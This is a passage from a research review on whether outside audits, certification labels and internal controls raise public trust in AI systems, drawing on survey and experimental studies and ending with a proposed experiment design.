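The appeals court's reasoning could also weaken safety regulation. A regulator that orders a developer to repair or withdraw a model relies on the developer's ability to change it after delivery. If the government treats that ability as a security risk, a developer may have a reason to give it up. The Pentagon and the developer could agree in advance who may change a model during military use, how much notice they must give, and what happens if someone discovers a dangerous fault.

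The case is a strong argument against giving officials broad discretion over AI companies, but a weaker one against outside intervention itself. The Pentagon was a customer in a dispute about contract terms, and it also held a power that could harm the company's business with others. A regulator that buys nothing from the developer does not have this conflict of interest, though politicians may still pressure it. Developers would also have a conflict of interest if all decisions were left to them, because they profit from releasing their models.

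Lawmakers can make misuse harder by listing the dangers that justify each intervention and requiring officials to publish their reasons, which courts can then compare with the evidence. This is much harder if the law allows an official to act on a vague ground such as "security", or if the government keeps the evidence secret. The EU's July amendment contains some protections against misuse. The AI Office may use information from its investigations of AI systems only for the purposes of the Act, must publish its decisions on violations, and must let a company respond to its preliminary findings.

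## Whether news of an outside check raises trust

Most people affected by an AI system will never read an audit report. An outside check can change their view of the system only if they hear about it, often through a certification label or seal. Hohma and Lütge expected outside monitoring to raise perceived trustworthiness but did not test this. In experiments, other researchers have told people that a system passed a check and measured their response.

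Much of what these researchers call "trust" is perceived trustworthiness. For instance, participants rate how strongly they agree that a system is competent. Questions about whether they would use the system come closer to measuring trust itself.

### The first two studies

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 others, who matched the Swiss population in age and gender. The researchers used an existing mark, the Digital Trust Label of the Swiss Digital Initiative, a non-profit foundation. To earn it, a company lets outside auditors check its service against 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users.

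Each survey participant picked one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music, route planning or price comparison). They rated from 0 to 100 how much they would trust each system and how willing they would be to use it. After reading about the label, they rated both systems again, assuming each had earned it.

With a label, average trust rose from 49 to 58 for high-stakes uses and from 67 to 73 for low-stakes uses. Willingness to use the system rose from 53 to 61 for high-stakes uses and from 72 to 76 for low-stakes uses. People trusted a labelled system for high-stakes uses less than an unlabelled one for low-stakes uses.

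Scharowski and colleagues report effect sizes from 0.27 to 0.51, which they call small to medium. Each is the average change in ratings divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes. Dividing by the standard deviation of people's first ratings instead gives smaller effects, from 0.18 to 0.30.

The survey's main weakness is that it had no control group. Everyone gave a second rating just after reading about the label, so some people may have raised their ratings because they guessed what the researchers expected. A group that rated the systems twice without hearing of a label would have shown how much of the rise had other causes. The survey also measured trust with a single question, and the foundation that owns the label partly funded it, though the foundation had no role in the design or analysis.

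Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024) found less support for labels in a preregistered online study, *In seal we trust?*. Seals generally did not affect trust in the AI system, but trust did rise among participants who trusted the issuing institution. This doesn't prove that a better-known issuer would have persuaded the others, because people who readily trust institutions may also trust AI systems more, whoever certifies them.

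Wischnewski and colleagues also asked participants what they expected from a seal. Participants most wanted a seal showing that someone had verified the system, but they understood this kind of seal least.

### Three experiments with an invented label

de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided the missing control group by showing the label to some participants and not to others. In the first two experiments, participants imagined applying for a job at a company that used MyJob, a fictional AI system that decides whom to invite for an interview.

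The first experiment had 128 participants, recruited through social media and direct messages. They were 28 years old on average, and about two thirds lived in Germany. The second had 232 participants, recruited the same way, and added a more detailed label listing the European expert group's seven requirements for trustworthy AI.

The third had 846 participants, chosen to resemble the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. Half rated two high-stakes systems, one for job applications and one for university admissions. The others rated two systems that recommend music and television series. Some participants saw the detailed label on one of their two systems, while the rest saw no label.

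In the third experiment, the label came with an explanation that described a foundation specialising in assessing AI and a panel of experts who had checked the system against the European criteria. Participants were therefore told about an outside check that had not taken place.

The table shows differences in average ratings on seven-point scales.

| Comparison | Competence | Goodwill and integrity | Intention to use |
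|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1:** simple label against no label | +0.95 | +0.84 | +1.10 |
| **Experiment 2:** simple label against no label | +2.06 | +1.53 | +2.21 |
| **Experiment 2:** detailed label against no label | +2.63 | +1.97 | +2.46 |
| **Experiment 3:** detailed label against no label | +0.79 | +0.94 | +0.64 |
| **Experiment 3:** unlabelled system, rated by people who also saw a labelled one, against the same system rated by people who saw no label | −0.30 | −0.13 (not significant) | −0.29 |

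The label raised ratings in every experiment, but by very different amounts. The simple label's effect was about twice as large in the second experiment as in the first, even though the system, label and recruitment method were the same. The third experiment probably gives the best estimate, because its sample was the largest and most representative. In that experiment, the label raised ratings by about 0.4 to 0.8 standard deviations. Average intention to use rose from 3.4 to 4.0, the midpoint of the scale, so the average participant went from mildly reluctant to indifferent.

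The last row shows that labelling one system can harm others. People who had seen a labelled system considered an unlabelled one less competent, and were less inclined to use it, than people who had not. Both groups rated the same unlabelled system, so nothing about it justified the lower ratings.

In the third experiment, however, each unlabelled system came with a statement that it had not received a certification label. Companies rarely disclose this in practice, so the experiment may exaggerate both the benefit of having a label and the harm of lacking one.

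de Almeida and colleagues also did not check whether participants had noticed or understood the label. And "intention to use" is an awkward measure for hiring software, since job applicants rarely get to choose whether an employer uses it. A label might make them more willing to apply, or merely less worried about something they can't avoid.

### What happens once people use the system

Participants in these three experiments only read about a system. Two other experiments let people use one, and there the label mattered less.

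In the first study, 644 people worked online with an AI system that identifies bacterial infestations. According to OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a consulting company's summary of the study, participants initially trusted certified systems more than uncertified ones (3.53 against 3.19 on average). They also reported being less vigilant towards certified systems (3.67 against 3.87). A certificate could thus lead people to watch a system less closely before they have used it.

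After participants had used the system, its reliability became the strongest influence on their trust, and certification no longer had a direct effect. But certification still had an indirect effect when the system performed badly. Participants had expected more of a certified system, so its errors disappointed them more, and those who were more disappointed tended to trust it less.

Suppose one user expects a certified system to be right 90% of the time, and another expects an uncertified one to be right 75% of the time. Both systems are actually right 70% of the time. The first user overestimated accuracy by 20 percentage points and the second by only 5.

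These results don't establish that people end up trusting a failed certified system less than a failed uncertified one. The loss of trust came only through disappointment, and other effects of the certificate may have offset it. Researchers also can't assign disappointment at random, so its link to lower trust may have other causes.

Certification helped people who used an unreliable system in one way, by leading them to follow its correct advice more often. People who have seen a system fail may reject its good advice along with the bad, and the certificate seems to have reduced this problem. This doesn't mean it helped them recognise bad advice.

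The other experiment found no effect on trust. OwnYourAI's *Explained or Certified?* summarises a study of 436 people who used an AI system that recommends breakfasts. They then saw a seal, an explanation of how the system worked, both, or neither. Average trust was 3.86 with the seal alone and 3.89 with neither, a difference chance could easily explain. The explanation improved participants' scores on factual questions about the system but didn't raise their trust either.

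The main weakness of the breakfast study is that it tested a new seal with no established reputation, and only for a low-stakes task. Its result may not apply to a well-known mark on a medical product.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in several ways at once, so none of the following explanations is certain.

The effect of a label may depend on the stakes, since people have more reason to seek reassurance about a loan decision than about a song. In the Swiss survey, 63% of participants preferred a label on the high-stakes system they had chosen, and 22% preferred one on the low-stakes system. Trust also rose more for high-stakes uses (9 points) than for low-stakes uses (7 points). But trust ratings for low-stakes uses started higher and varied less, and the two increases were almost equal relative to the variation in ratings.

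de Almeida and colleagues found no significant difference between high and low stakes in a much larger sample. Their label raised trust even in music recommendations. Low stakes alone therefore can't explain why the seal on the breakfast system had no effect.

The issuer's reputation may explain more. Wischnewski and colleagues found a benefit only among people who trusted the issuer, and the seal on the breakfast system was unknown, so nobody had reason to trust it. The label in *Beyond Black Boxes* was new too, but its explanation mentioned a specialised foundation, a panel of experts and criteria from a European Commission group. Participants may have transferred their trust in these bodies to the label.

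The label's wording also matters. In the second of the three experiments, the detailed label raised competence ratings by about half a point more than the simple one did. Participants may have found the seven requirements informative, or they may have been impressed by a longer list. De Almeida and colleagues did not test what participants understood, so the result doesn't show that the detailed label led to better judgements.

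The label's effect also depended on whether people had used the system: it was clear when they had only a written description, and small or absent after they had used it. This makes sense if people rely on a label when they lack other evidence, since those who have watched the system make several recommendations need the label less.

On this explanation, labels should influence people most when they can't observe a system's performance themselves. A rejected job applicant, for example, sees one decision and can't tell whether it was typical. Labels on such systems therefore have a lasting influence, and misleading ones do more harm because the applicant's own experience won't correct them.

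### How a label can raise trust without any rise in trustworthiness

*The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026) shows that people readily respond to a trustworthiness label even when it isn't based on any assessment. In the study, 100 people in Germany and Austria saw pictures of invented smart fridges and voice assistants. Some products had no label, and others had a traffic-light label, assigned at random by a computer, that indicated low, intermediate or high trustworthiness.

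Participants rated their trust on a five-point scale. They trusted products with a higher level more, were more willing to use them and would have paid more for them. The statistical evidence for these effects was extremely strong. The products were fictional, so they could not differ in actual trustworthiness. Short advertising slogans had no effect on the same ratings.

Participants in Pfeuffer's study learned that the label reflected the seven European criteria, but not who had applied them. The study therefore shows that people respond to a rating, but it did not test whether they would respond differently to one from an outside body. Most participants were men and about half had a university degree, so the result may not hold for the general public.

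A label from a real audit can also raise trust without changing the system. This is harmless, and even useful, if people previously trusted the system too little. For example, nurses who underrate a thoroughly tested program for ranking emergency patients would be right to trust it more after hearing of a sound audit, even if the auditor found nothing to repair.

A label does harm when it raises trust in systems that don't deserve it. Suppose there are 200 hiring programs, 100 sound and 100 faulty. A strict auditor passes 90 of the sound ones and 10 of the faulty ones, so 90% of the programs with its label are sound. A lenient auditor passes 95 of the sound ones and 85 of the faulty ones, so only about 53% of the programs with its label are sound. An employer choosing blindly would get a sound program 50% of the time, so the lenient auditor's label is almost useless. But if it looks like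 the strict auditor's label, employers will probably trust it just as much.

How suspicious people should be of an unlabelled system depends on how many developers apply for certification. In the same example, if all 200 developers apply to the strict auditor, only 10 of the 100 unlabelled programs are sound. If only 20 apply, half of them with sound programs, the auditor labels nine sound programs and one faulty one. Of the 190 programs left, 91 are sound, or about 48%, so a missing label gives an employer almost no reason for distrust. While certification is voluntary and rare, the lower ratings that de Almeida and colleagues found would mostly hurt developers who have not applied, including small companies that can't afford an audit.

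A label can also mislead when the check behind it was strict but narrow. The Digital Trust Label covers security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment, but some of Scharowski and colleagues' interviewees noted that it included no measure of the AI's accuracy. They worried that without such a measure, people might trust a system blindly. An applicant who sees the label on hiring software could think it means the software picks the best candidates, which the auditors never examined.

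### Telling the public about a check

Anyone who announces an outside check should aim for calibrated trust, which rises if the findings are good, falls if they are bad, and changes only as much as the check justifies. The experiments and interviews suggest what such an announcement needs to contain.

An announcement of an audit should name the version of the system and the question the auditor asked, in words that readers will understand the same way the auditor does. Of the 12 people Scharowski and colleagues interviewed, 11 thought the label's definition of security matched what they had in mind, but only two thought its definition of "fair user interaction" did. "The auditor compared how often the software selects men and women" is harder to misread than "the software is fair".

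People want to know who carried out a check and whether that body is independent. When Scharowski and colleagues asked survey participants who should award a label, 49% named the government and 37% a non-governmental organisation. OwnYourAI's *Certified AI System = Trustworthy?* summarises interviews with 15 AI experts and 15 lay users, and both groups also preferred independent certifiers. An announcement should also disclose who chose and paid the auditor.

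These interviews show what people say they want, and the groups are too small to represent the public, but they do help identify where expectations differ. Lay users viewed certification more favourably than the experts, who wanted to know how robust the process was. A label that satisfies the public may therefore not convince specialists, who will need access to the full report.

Lay users in the same interviews favoured annual checks, while the experts wanted a new check whenever a system was updated. The experts' proposal suits fast-changing AI systems better, but an announcement can serve both groups by giving the date of the check, an expiry date and the system changes that would invalidate the check sooner.

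An announcement of an audit should list what the auditor did not test and, where possible, give the system's error rate. An employer who knows that a program wrongly rejects about 5 in 100 qualified applicants will be less surprised by a wrong rejection and has a reason to keep a person involved. Stating the error rate may make the announcement less persuasive at first, but it should reduce the disappointment that lowers trust later.

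A notice for job applicants could read as follows:

> On 2 November 2026, the Example Institute tested version 4.2 of this software on 10,000 past applications. It compared how often the software selects equally qualified men and women, and found a difference of 1 percentage point. It did not test for bias by age or disability, or test whether the software picks the best candidates. The regulator chose the Institute, and a levy on all suppliers paid for the test. The result expires on 2 November 2027, or earlier if the supplier changes how the software ranks people. You can check whether the result is still valid in the public register.

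Many people won't read even a notice this short. One of Scharowski and colleagues' interviewees dismissed the label's criteria as beautiful words. The employer can put the notice's first two sentences and the list of what was not tested next to the application form, and link to the rest. It should not cut the limits to shorten the notice, because people would then see only the favourable part.

The register also helps against fraud. Scharowski and colleagues note that some products carry the CE mark, which indicates compliance with European product rules, without meeting the required standards. The interviewed experts suggested technical protections such as digital labels that a computer can verify, while lay users put more weight on strict laws and penalties. Both approaches need a reliable record of which labels are genuine.

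Systems without a label also need an entry in a register. Pfeuffer found that people rated unlabelled products about the same as those with an intermediate rating, which may be far too generous or too harsh for a particular product. A register can show which systems failed an audit and which no auditor has examined. Without it, a developer that fails an audit can appear never to have applied for one.

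Pfeuffer recommends compulsory labels with several levels, partly for this reason. A red label would warn people about a poor system, whereas under a simple pass mark the system would just go unlabelled. But Pfeuffer acknowledges that nobody yet has adequate objective criteria for assigning the levels. Until someone develops them, a single colour covering seven requirements could hide a serious weakness in one behind good results in the others.

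When a certified system fails, the issuer should promptly announce whether the fault was within the scope of its check. Otherwise, users must decide for themselves whether the auditor missed the fault or never looked for it. If the fault was within scope, the issuer should suspend the certificate while it investigates. If it was outside, the issuer will be more convincing if it can point to limits stated in the original notice than if it first explains them after the failure.

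An issuer can test a notice before publishing it. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) criticise the common practice of measuring trust through general ratings that are not tied to objective evidence of performance. In their experiment, 418 people in the UK evaluated 15 cases with an AI system that classifies skin lesions. The design separates people's initial expectations from the performance they experience.

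A test of a notice could take this approach with one sound system and one weak one, each with an accurate notice. Suppose that without a notice, people rate their trust in the sound system at 60 out of 100 and in the weak one at 55. If the notices change these ratings to 70 and 40, readers are using the content. If the ratings rise to 70 and 65, readers are responding only to the existence of a check, and the issuer should rewrite the notice before anyone relies on it.

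## Whether outside checks raise trust more than internal controls

The experiments with labels and seals mostly compared a system that had passed a check with one that hadn't. But a developer deciding whether to pay for an outside audit could instead have its own staff run the same tests and publish the result. No published experiment appears to have directly compared how much people trust these two kinds of check, though there are good reasons to expect them to trust the outside one more. The closest studies varied other things, such as whether a colleague had verified an AI system's advice, or who writes the rules for AI.

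### Why the source of a check might matter

Members of a developer's safety team usually gain from a favourable result. They may own shares in the company, and their managers want to release the product. An outside checker has less to gain, provided the developer can't punish it for bad news. Readers should therefore discount a favourable internal report but take an unfavourable one very seriously, because employees seldom invent bad news about their own company.

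Suppose half of all hiring programs are faulty. An internal team rejects 40% of the faulty programs and 1% of the sound ones. An outside auditor rejects 80% of the faulty programs but, because it knows the programs less well, also rejects 10% of the sound ones.

| | Internal team | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance that a program is sound after it passes** | 62% | 82% |
| **Chance that a program is faulty after it fails** | 98% | 89% |

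In this example, the outside auditor's approval deserves more trust than the internal team's, but the internal team's warning is more convincing than the auditor's. If the auditor gets most of its income from the developer, its approval may deserve no more trust than the internal team's.

A developer's decision to submit to an outside check can also be informative, because a developer with something to hide has more to lose from scrutiny. Suppose an audit costs $1 million, a favourable report brings in $10 million, and a published unfavourable report loses the developer $20 million. A careful developer has a 95% chance of passing and gains $7.5 million on average. A developer with hidden faults has a 30% chance of passing and loses $12 million on average, so it does not volunteer. Buyers can then infer that a developer that does volunteer is more likely to be careful.

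This inference fails if developers can withhold unfavourable reports. A developer with hidden faults would then risk only the $1 million fee for a 30% chance of $10 million, an average gain of $2 million, so it would volunteer too. The signal therefore depends more on the developer giving up control over publication than on who employs the auditor. An internal team with a protected right to publish everything could send a similar signal, although its members would still depend on the company for their careers.

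*The Sanction of Authority* (2021) proposes that members of the public who trust AI do so because they believe the wider system around it has mechanisms for ensuring trustworthiness, not because they have judged individual AI systems. Airline passengers similarly board a plane without asking who inspected it. This kind of trust differs from trust in the companies that make or use AI. If the argument is right, internal controls will reassure mainly people who already trust the company. People also have to see that the mechanisms work, so an auditor that nobody has heard of may reassure very few of them.

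People also need a reason to trust whoever carries out an outside check. *The Many Facets of Trust in AI* (2022), a review of research, notes that some researchers proposed audits to create trust in AI, and that the field then had to work out how to create trust in the audits. Hiring an auditor helps only if people find the auditor easier to trust than the developer. The study of seals by Wischnewski and colleagues fits this view, since seals raised trust only among people who trusted the issuer.

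### The case for independent certification

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) makes a detailed case for independent bodies to certify AI systems. It starts from the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers can't tell good products from bad ones and so pay the same for both.

Suppose a careful developer spends $80,000 to supply a hiring program that is worth $100,000 to an employer. A careless developer spends $30,000 to supply one worth $40,000. If half the programs are of each kind and employers can't tell them apart, they will pay $70,000 at most. Careful developers lose at least $10,000 on every sale and eventually leave the market. Employers then know that only careless developers remain and pay no more than $40,000.

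A careful developer could publish its own test results, but Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that honesty can put it at a disadvantage. A company that documents its system's weaknesses shows regulators, competitors and people who might sue it where to look, while a rival that discloses little avoids this risk. The researchers add that unverified disclosures create only limited trust anyway.

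A detailed public audit report would expose the same weaknesses. A certificate gives only a pass or a grade, which protects the developer but tells the public less. The disadvantage of disclosure would also shrink if every developer had to undergo the same audit, because none could stay silent about its weaknesses.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues also argue that internal controls are fragile. Meta disbanded its responsible AI team, Microsoft closed its ethics and society division, and OpenAI repeatedly reorganised its safety teams. Companies can make such changes without outsiders seeing much of them. This is good reason to doubt that an internal control will last, but a voluntary agreement with an outside evaluator can also end when the company's priorities change.

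#### How far the evidence goes

Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2025 US survey by the Pew Research Center as evidence of a problem. In the survey, 59% of the public and 55% of AI experts had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. A company that vouches for its own system therefore starts at a disadvantage with most people. But the figures don't show whether those people would trust an auditor more, particularly one the company had hired.

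A survey of 56 venture capital investors has the same limitation. Of these, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good. Such investors could use help from someone with more expertise, who could be an outside certifier or an expert they hire themselves.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues also graded ten existing instruments for governing AI, including laws, standards, labels and companies' internal toolkits. Only the Digital Trust Label received the top grade for sending a signal the market can use. The internal toolkits received the lowest grade on this criterion and on assurance. These grades are judgements made from documents by people who support certification, and they don't measure how buyers or the public respond.

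Trust rose in Scharowski and colleagues' survey about the Digital Trust Label, but they didn't compare the label with a company's own statement that it had met the same criteria. It is therefore unknown how much of the rise came from the auditors' independence, even though the label has the best grade of the instruments.

The central claim of *Closing the AI Trust Gap* is that developers "cannot earn trust through self-attestation". Papakonstantinou and colleagues offer no experiment to support it. Verma and colleagues say the public doesn't see internal audits as credible, but they cite earlier work for this and did not measure it themselves. The claim about self-attestation is probably too strong as a general rule, because people rely on many products without knowing whether anyone outside the company has tested them. A weaker claim, that an outside check raises trust more than an otherwise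 identical internal one, is plausible but untested.

Experience in other industries shows that certification can spread without gaining the public's trust. SOC 2, a voluntary independent audit of how securely a company handles its customers' data, spread because large business customers began to demand it from suppliers. Those customers have staff who can read an audit report and the power to buy elsewhere. Job applicants have neither, so the success of SOC 2 is better evidence of how employers would respond to certification than of how applicants would.

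The Digital Trust Council, to which one of the co-authors belongs, published the paper. Papakonstantinou and colleagues acknowledge that industry could capture the certifiers, and that buyers might care more about price, speed or brand than about a certificate. They therefore want certificates to count in purchasing rules, insurance prices and investors' decisions, where they could change a developer's behaviour even if the public never noticed them.

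### The argument that checking damages trust

Adding more checks might reduce trust. The philosopher Onora O'Neill's BBC Reith Lectures in April 2002 were about accountability and the cynicism that was damaging trust in Britain's public professions, according to Times Higher Education's *In the news* (2002). The publisher's note to the printed lectures, reproduced in Diversity Reading List's *O'Neill, Onora. A Question of Trust*, raises the possibility that complex systems of accountability and control themselves damage trust.

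According to Psych Safety's *A Question of Trust*, a short summary of the lectures, O'Neill argued that the spread of such systems had undermined trust instead of building it. Organisations learned to appear accountable, and checklists, safety audits and published rankings made them look transparent while making it harder for people to give an honest account of their work.

An AI developer could have the same problem. Suppose an engineer writes frank memos about a model's possible dangers. Once outside auditors start reading every memo, the company's lawyers ask staff to avoid speculation, and the engineer raises doubts only in conversation. The auditors now find few concerns in the records, so the developer looks more trustworthy than before, but its managers and auditors both know less about the model. If an accident later reveals what the engineer knew, the public may lose trust in both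 the developer and the auditors.

Research on auditing partly supports this concern. Verma and colleagues cite Michael Power's description of an audit as an active process of making things auditable. A company may change what it records, and how, so that an auditor has something to examine. This can help, as when a developer starts to log its training runs properly. It can also draw attention away from whatever is hard to record, such as whether staff feel free to object to a release.

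O'Neill criticises certain kinds of checking but doesn't argue for internal controls as such. A company's own compliance department can produce empty checklists just as easily as an outside auditor. But the risk may be greater with outsiders, because they rely more on standard documents. Interviews kept confidential from management could reduce that risk.

O'Neill has also warned against treating polls as evidence that something deserves trust. In a note to *Trust and Accountability in a Digital Age* (2019), O'Neill accepts consumer rankings as a guide for placing trust only if a representative sample has rated a standardised product. Surveys about "AI" rarely ask about a standardised product, since one respondent may be thinking of a chatbot and another of software that reads X-rays. Even if trust rose in such a poll after a new audit law, that wouldn't show that the audits were any good.

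#### Institutions that assume the worst

One reply to O'Neill comes from democratic theory. The sociologist Piotr Sztompka argued that democracies can create a culture of trust because they build distrust into their institutions. Regular elections, independent courts and limits on each office are all designed on the assumption that people in power may abuse it. Citizens can then risk trusting officials because they have some protection if the officials turn out to be dishonest. Similarly, a court uses twelve jurors instead of one partly because any one of them might be corrupt.

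Applying this approach to AI would mean assuming that developers may hide faults and that auditors may be lazy, biased or afraid of losing a client. The institutions that oversee AI could rotate auditors, have more than one person make important decisions, let affected people appeal, and publish evidence of how well the auditors perform. This also helps with the problem of who checks the checkers, because no single body has to be beyond suspicion. A regulator can inspect an auditor, a court can overrule the regulator, and journalists can investigate all of them.

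These safeguards can conflict. A rotation rule may force an auditor to leave just as they begin to understand a developer's systems. Decision-makers in a group can pool their knowledge, but they can also reinforce one another's mistakes. Making institutions more trustworthy in this way gives people better reason to trust them, but doesn't guarantee that they will. Someone who hears about several layers of inspection might feel reassured, or might worry that the technology is dangerous enough to need them all.

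O'Neill's worry and this reply can both be right, since some checks can deserve trust while others produce empty paperwork. To look for signs of damage at a particular developer, an oversight body could count the concerns that staff put in writing before and after outside monitoring begins, and interview staff in confidence about concerns they didn't write down. If written concerns fall while unwritten ones rise, monitoring has probably made staff more guarded. If both fall, staff may have fewer problems to report.

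### An experiment with a colleague's check

Zysk, Markus and colleagues tested whether people use an AI system's advice more when someone else has checked it (*The Impact of Direct and Third-Party Control*, 2026). In their online experiment, 181 participants played a team leader filling a vacancy. They read a job profile and then three applications, one at a time. For each application, they rated how well the applicant fitted the job, saw a recommendation, and then rated the fit again, and they could keep their first rating.

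The recommendation supposedly came from an AI system called TalentMatchPro. The system didn't exist, and the researchers had written its recommendations in advance. They randomly assigned participants to one of four groups:

- **Low control** (46 people): participants received the system's recommendation with no further information about control.
- **Direct control** (44 people): participants could set the system's priorities, such as work experience or communication skills, and decide whether it should add further information, such as photos.
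- **Third-party use** (47 people): participants learned that the recommendation came from a colleague who had used the system.
- **Third-party verification** (44 people): participants learned that an experienced colleague had verified the system's recommendations.

Zysk and colleagues measured the "weight of advice", which is how far people move from their first rating towards the recommendation:

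weight of advice = (final rating − first rating) ÷ (recommendation − first rating)

Suppose a participant first rates an applicant at 60 out of 100, the system recommends 80, and the participant's final rating is 65. The weight of advice is (65 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60), or 0.25, because the participant moved a quarter of the way toward the recommendation. The weight is 0 if the participant ignores the advice, 1 if they accept it completely, and negative if they move away from it.

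The formula divides by zero when the first rating equals the recommendation, so Zysk and colleagues excluded eight people whose ratings matched it. Values also become erratic when the two numbers are close. A participant who starts at 78, sees a recommendation of 80 and ends at 74 gets a weight of −2, although the rating changed by only 4 points. This may help explain why individual results varied so much around the averages.

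| Group | Average weight of advice | Standard deviation | Difference from low control | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Low control** | 0.06 | 0.64 | – | – |
| **Direct control** | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.023 |
| **Third-party use** | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.068 |
| **Third-party verification** | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.011 |

A p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least as large as the one observed if the groups don't really differ. Because Zysk and colleagues made four comparisons, and each one adds a chance of a false alarm, they divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by four and required a p-value below 0.0125. Only the difference between verification and low control met this threshold.

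Verification and direct control may work about equally well. Their averages, 0.33 and 0.30, are almost the same, and direct control would have met the usual significance threshold of 0.05. In the fourth comparison, Zysk and colleagues tested direct control against the two third-party groups combined and found a difference of 0.01 (p = 0.904). The standard error was 0.09, so the data are compatible with a true difference of almost 0.2 in either direction. The experiment was too small to establish whether it matters who exercises control.

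The reported statistics are also inconsistent. For the overall test, which found a difference among the four groups (p = 0.041), Zysk and colleagues report 183 degrees of freedom within the groups. The number should be 177, which is the 181 participants minus the four groups. Both the 183 and the reported effect size fit a sample of 187 people, so this may not be a simple misprint. The mismatch barely affects the p-value, but readers can't be sure which participants the analysis included.

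#### What the verifier's position means

The study is relevant to the choice between internal and external checks but does not test it. The verifier was an experienced colleague, so participants probably imagined someone at the company that was using the software, who would be neither on the developer's staff nor an independent auditor. Zysk and colleagues call this person a third party because they stand between the user and the AI system, but in debates about audits the term usually means someone independent of the company being audited.

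Participants followed the advice more when someone in their own workplace had verified it, which is, if anything, a reason to doubt that only outsiders can reassure people. They may have trusted a colleague to share their interests and know what the job required. An outside auditor might have had a larger effect because it was independent, or a smaller one because participants didn't know it.

The colleague also verified particular recommendations, while an auditor normally tests a whole system. Knowing that someone has looked at this applicant's result may be more persuasive than knowing that a laboratory tested the software last spring. Zysk and colleagues suggest comparing the two, but note that having a person verify every output won't always be practical.

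The weight of advice measures how much participants used the advice, which is related to trust but not the same. The experiment also did not test whether participants were right to follow the advice. If the recommendations had been poor, the colleague's verification would have led to worse hiring decisions. The sample was mostly young, female and well educated, and with only three applications, participants had little time to form an opinion of the system.

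### Whom people want in charge

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a much larger study of public preferences. In December 2025, they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each respondent saw nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and chose one proposal from each pair. Three pairs concerned the workplace, three policing and three warfare.

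Lundgren and Tallberg randomly varied whether the proposals aimed at safety or innovation, whether government authorities or technology firms would develop the regulation, and whether it would apply nationally or internationally. Because these features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one influenced people's choices.

On average, respondents preferred government authorities to technology firms by only about 3 percentage points, choosing roughly 51.5% of the proposals with government in charge and 48.5% of those with firms in charge. They preferred safety to innovation by 12 points, so they seemed to care much more about the purpose of the rules than about who would write them.

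The preference for government also varied by country and subject:

| | Preferred government | No clear preference | Preferred firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| **By country** | China, Germany, United Kingdom, United States | India, South Africa | Brazil, slightly |
| **By subject** | Policing, warfare | Workplace | – |

The workplace result is the most relevant to hiring software. Respondents overall had no clear preference between firms and government, though those in Brazil and South Africa slightly preferred firms. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people may see firms as the natural authority in the workplace, and that people in countries where the state is less able to govern complex technology may be more open to private alternatives.

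The preference for government was also 4.0 points stronger in the second set of three pairs, and 2.9 points stronger in the third, than in the first. If the average was about 3 points, the preference in the first set must have been only about 1 point. People may have developed a view as they thought about the issue, or settled on a simple rule to get through a repetitive task.

People with more confidence in their government preferred it more strongly, but even those with high trust in technology companies slightly preferred government. Announcing that the government checked a system could therefore reassure one person and worry another. A developer operating in several countries can't assume that the same kind of checker will be the most persuasive everywhere.

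These results are only indirect evidence about outside checks. Lundgren and Tallberg asked who should develop regulation, not who should test whether a company follows it. Someone might want engineers at technology firms to write the rules, because they know the subject, and an independent inspector to enforce them. Choosing a proposal also doesn't reveal trust, since a person may prefer government to companies while trusting neither.

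### Why existing surveys don't settle it

Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite general survey findings about trust in AI. In one of the surveys, a 2025 global study by Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, fewer than half of respondents said they trusted AI systems. This figure measures how much people trust AI but not what would change their trust. A survey could ask people directly how much an internal review and an independent audit would each raise their trust in an AI system.

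Zysk and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by the software company Salesforce that asked what would increase trust. Respondents could choose several answers, and the most common were transparency (42%), human validation of the AI's outputs (35%) and more control for users (32%). "Human validation" could mean a check by the developer, the company using the system or an independent auditor, so the answers don't distinguish internal checks from outside ones.

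Asking people about each kind of assurance separately would help, but an experiment that shows each person only one kind of check and then compares the groups avoids two problems with asking. People tend to approve of every safeguard on a list. They may also say that an independent audit matters to them because that sounds sensible, then ignore audits when they apply for a job.

### An experiment to compare them

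A direct test would vary both who checked the system and whether the checker could stop its release. It should vary these separately because outside monitors often lack the power to stop a release, while some internal committees have it. Otherwise, participants told about an "independent regulator" might trust the system more because they assume that a regulator can ban it, and the researchers would wrongly credit the regulator's independence.

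Each participant would read about the same hiring program and one of these four checks:

| | Could not stop the release | Could stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| **Internal checker** | The developer's own safety team tested the program and gave its findings to management. | The developer's own safety team tested the program and had the power to block its release. |
| **Outside checker** | An independent institute tested the program and gave its findings to management. | An independent institute tested the program and had the power to block its release. |

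Everything else has to stay the same, including the tests, the result and the checkers' qualifications. The notice should also state that the developer neither chose nor paid the institute, since participants would otherwise make their own assumptions. Each person should see only one version, because a direct comparison could exaggerate the difference between checkers. De Almeida and colleagues found a similar effect when seeing a labelled system lowered ratings of an unlabelled one.

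Participants would then rate the program's trustworthiness and say whether they would let it assess their own application. They should also rate how independent and competent the checker seemed, and estimate the chance that it would have reported a serious fault. If outsiders seem more independent but less competent, the two effects could cancel out, and the average trust rating alone would not show either one. A final question should test whether participants remember who did the check.

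#### How many people it needs

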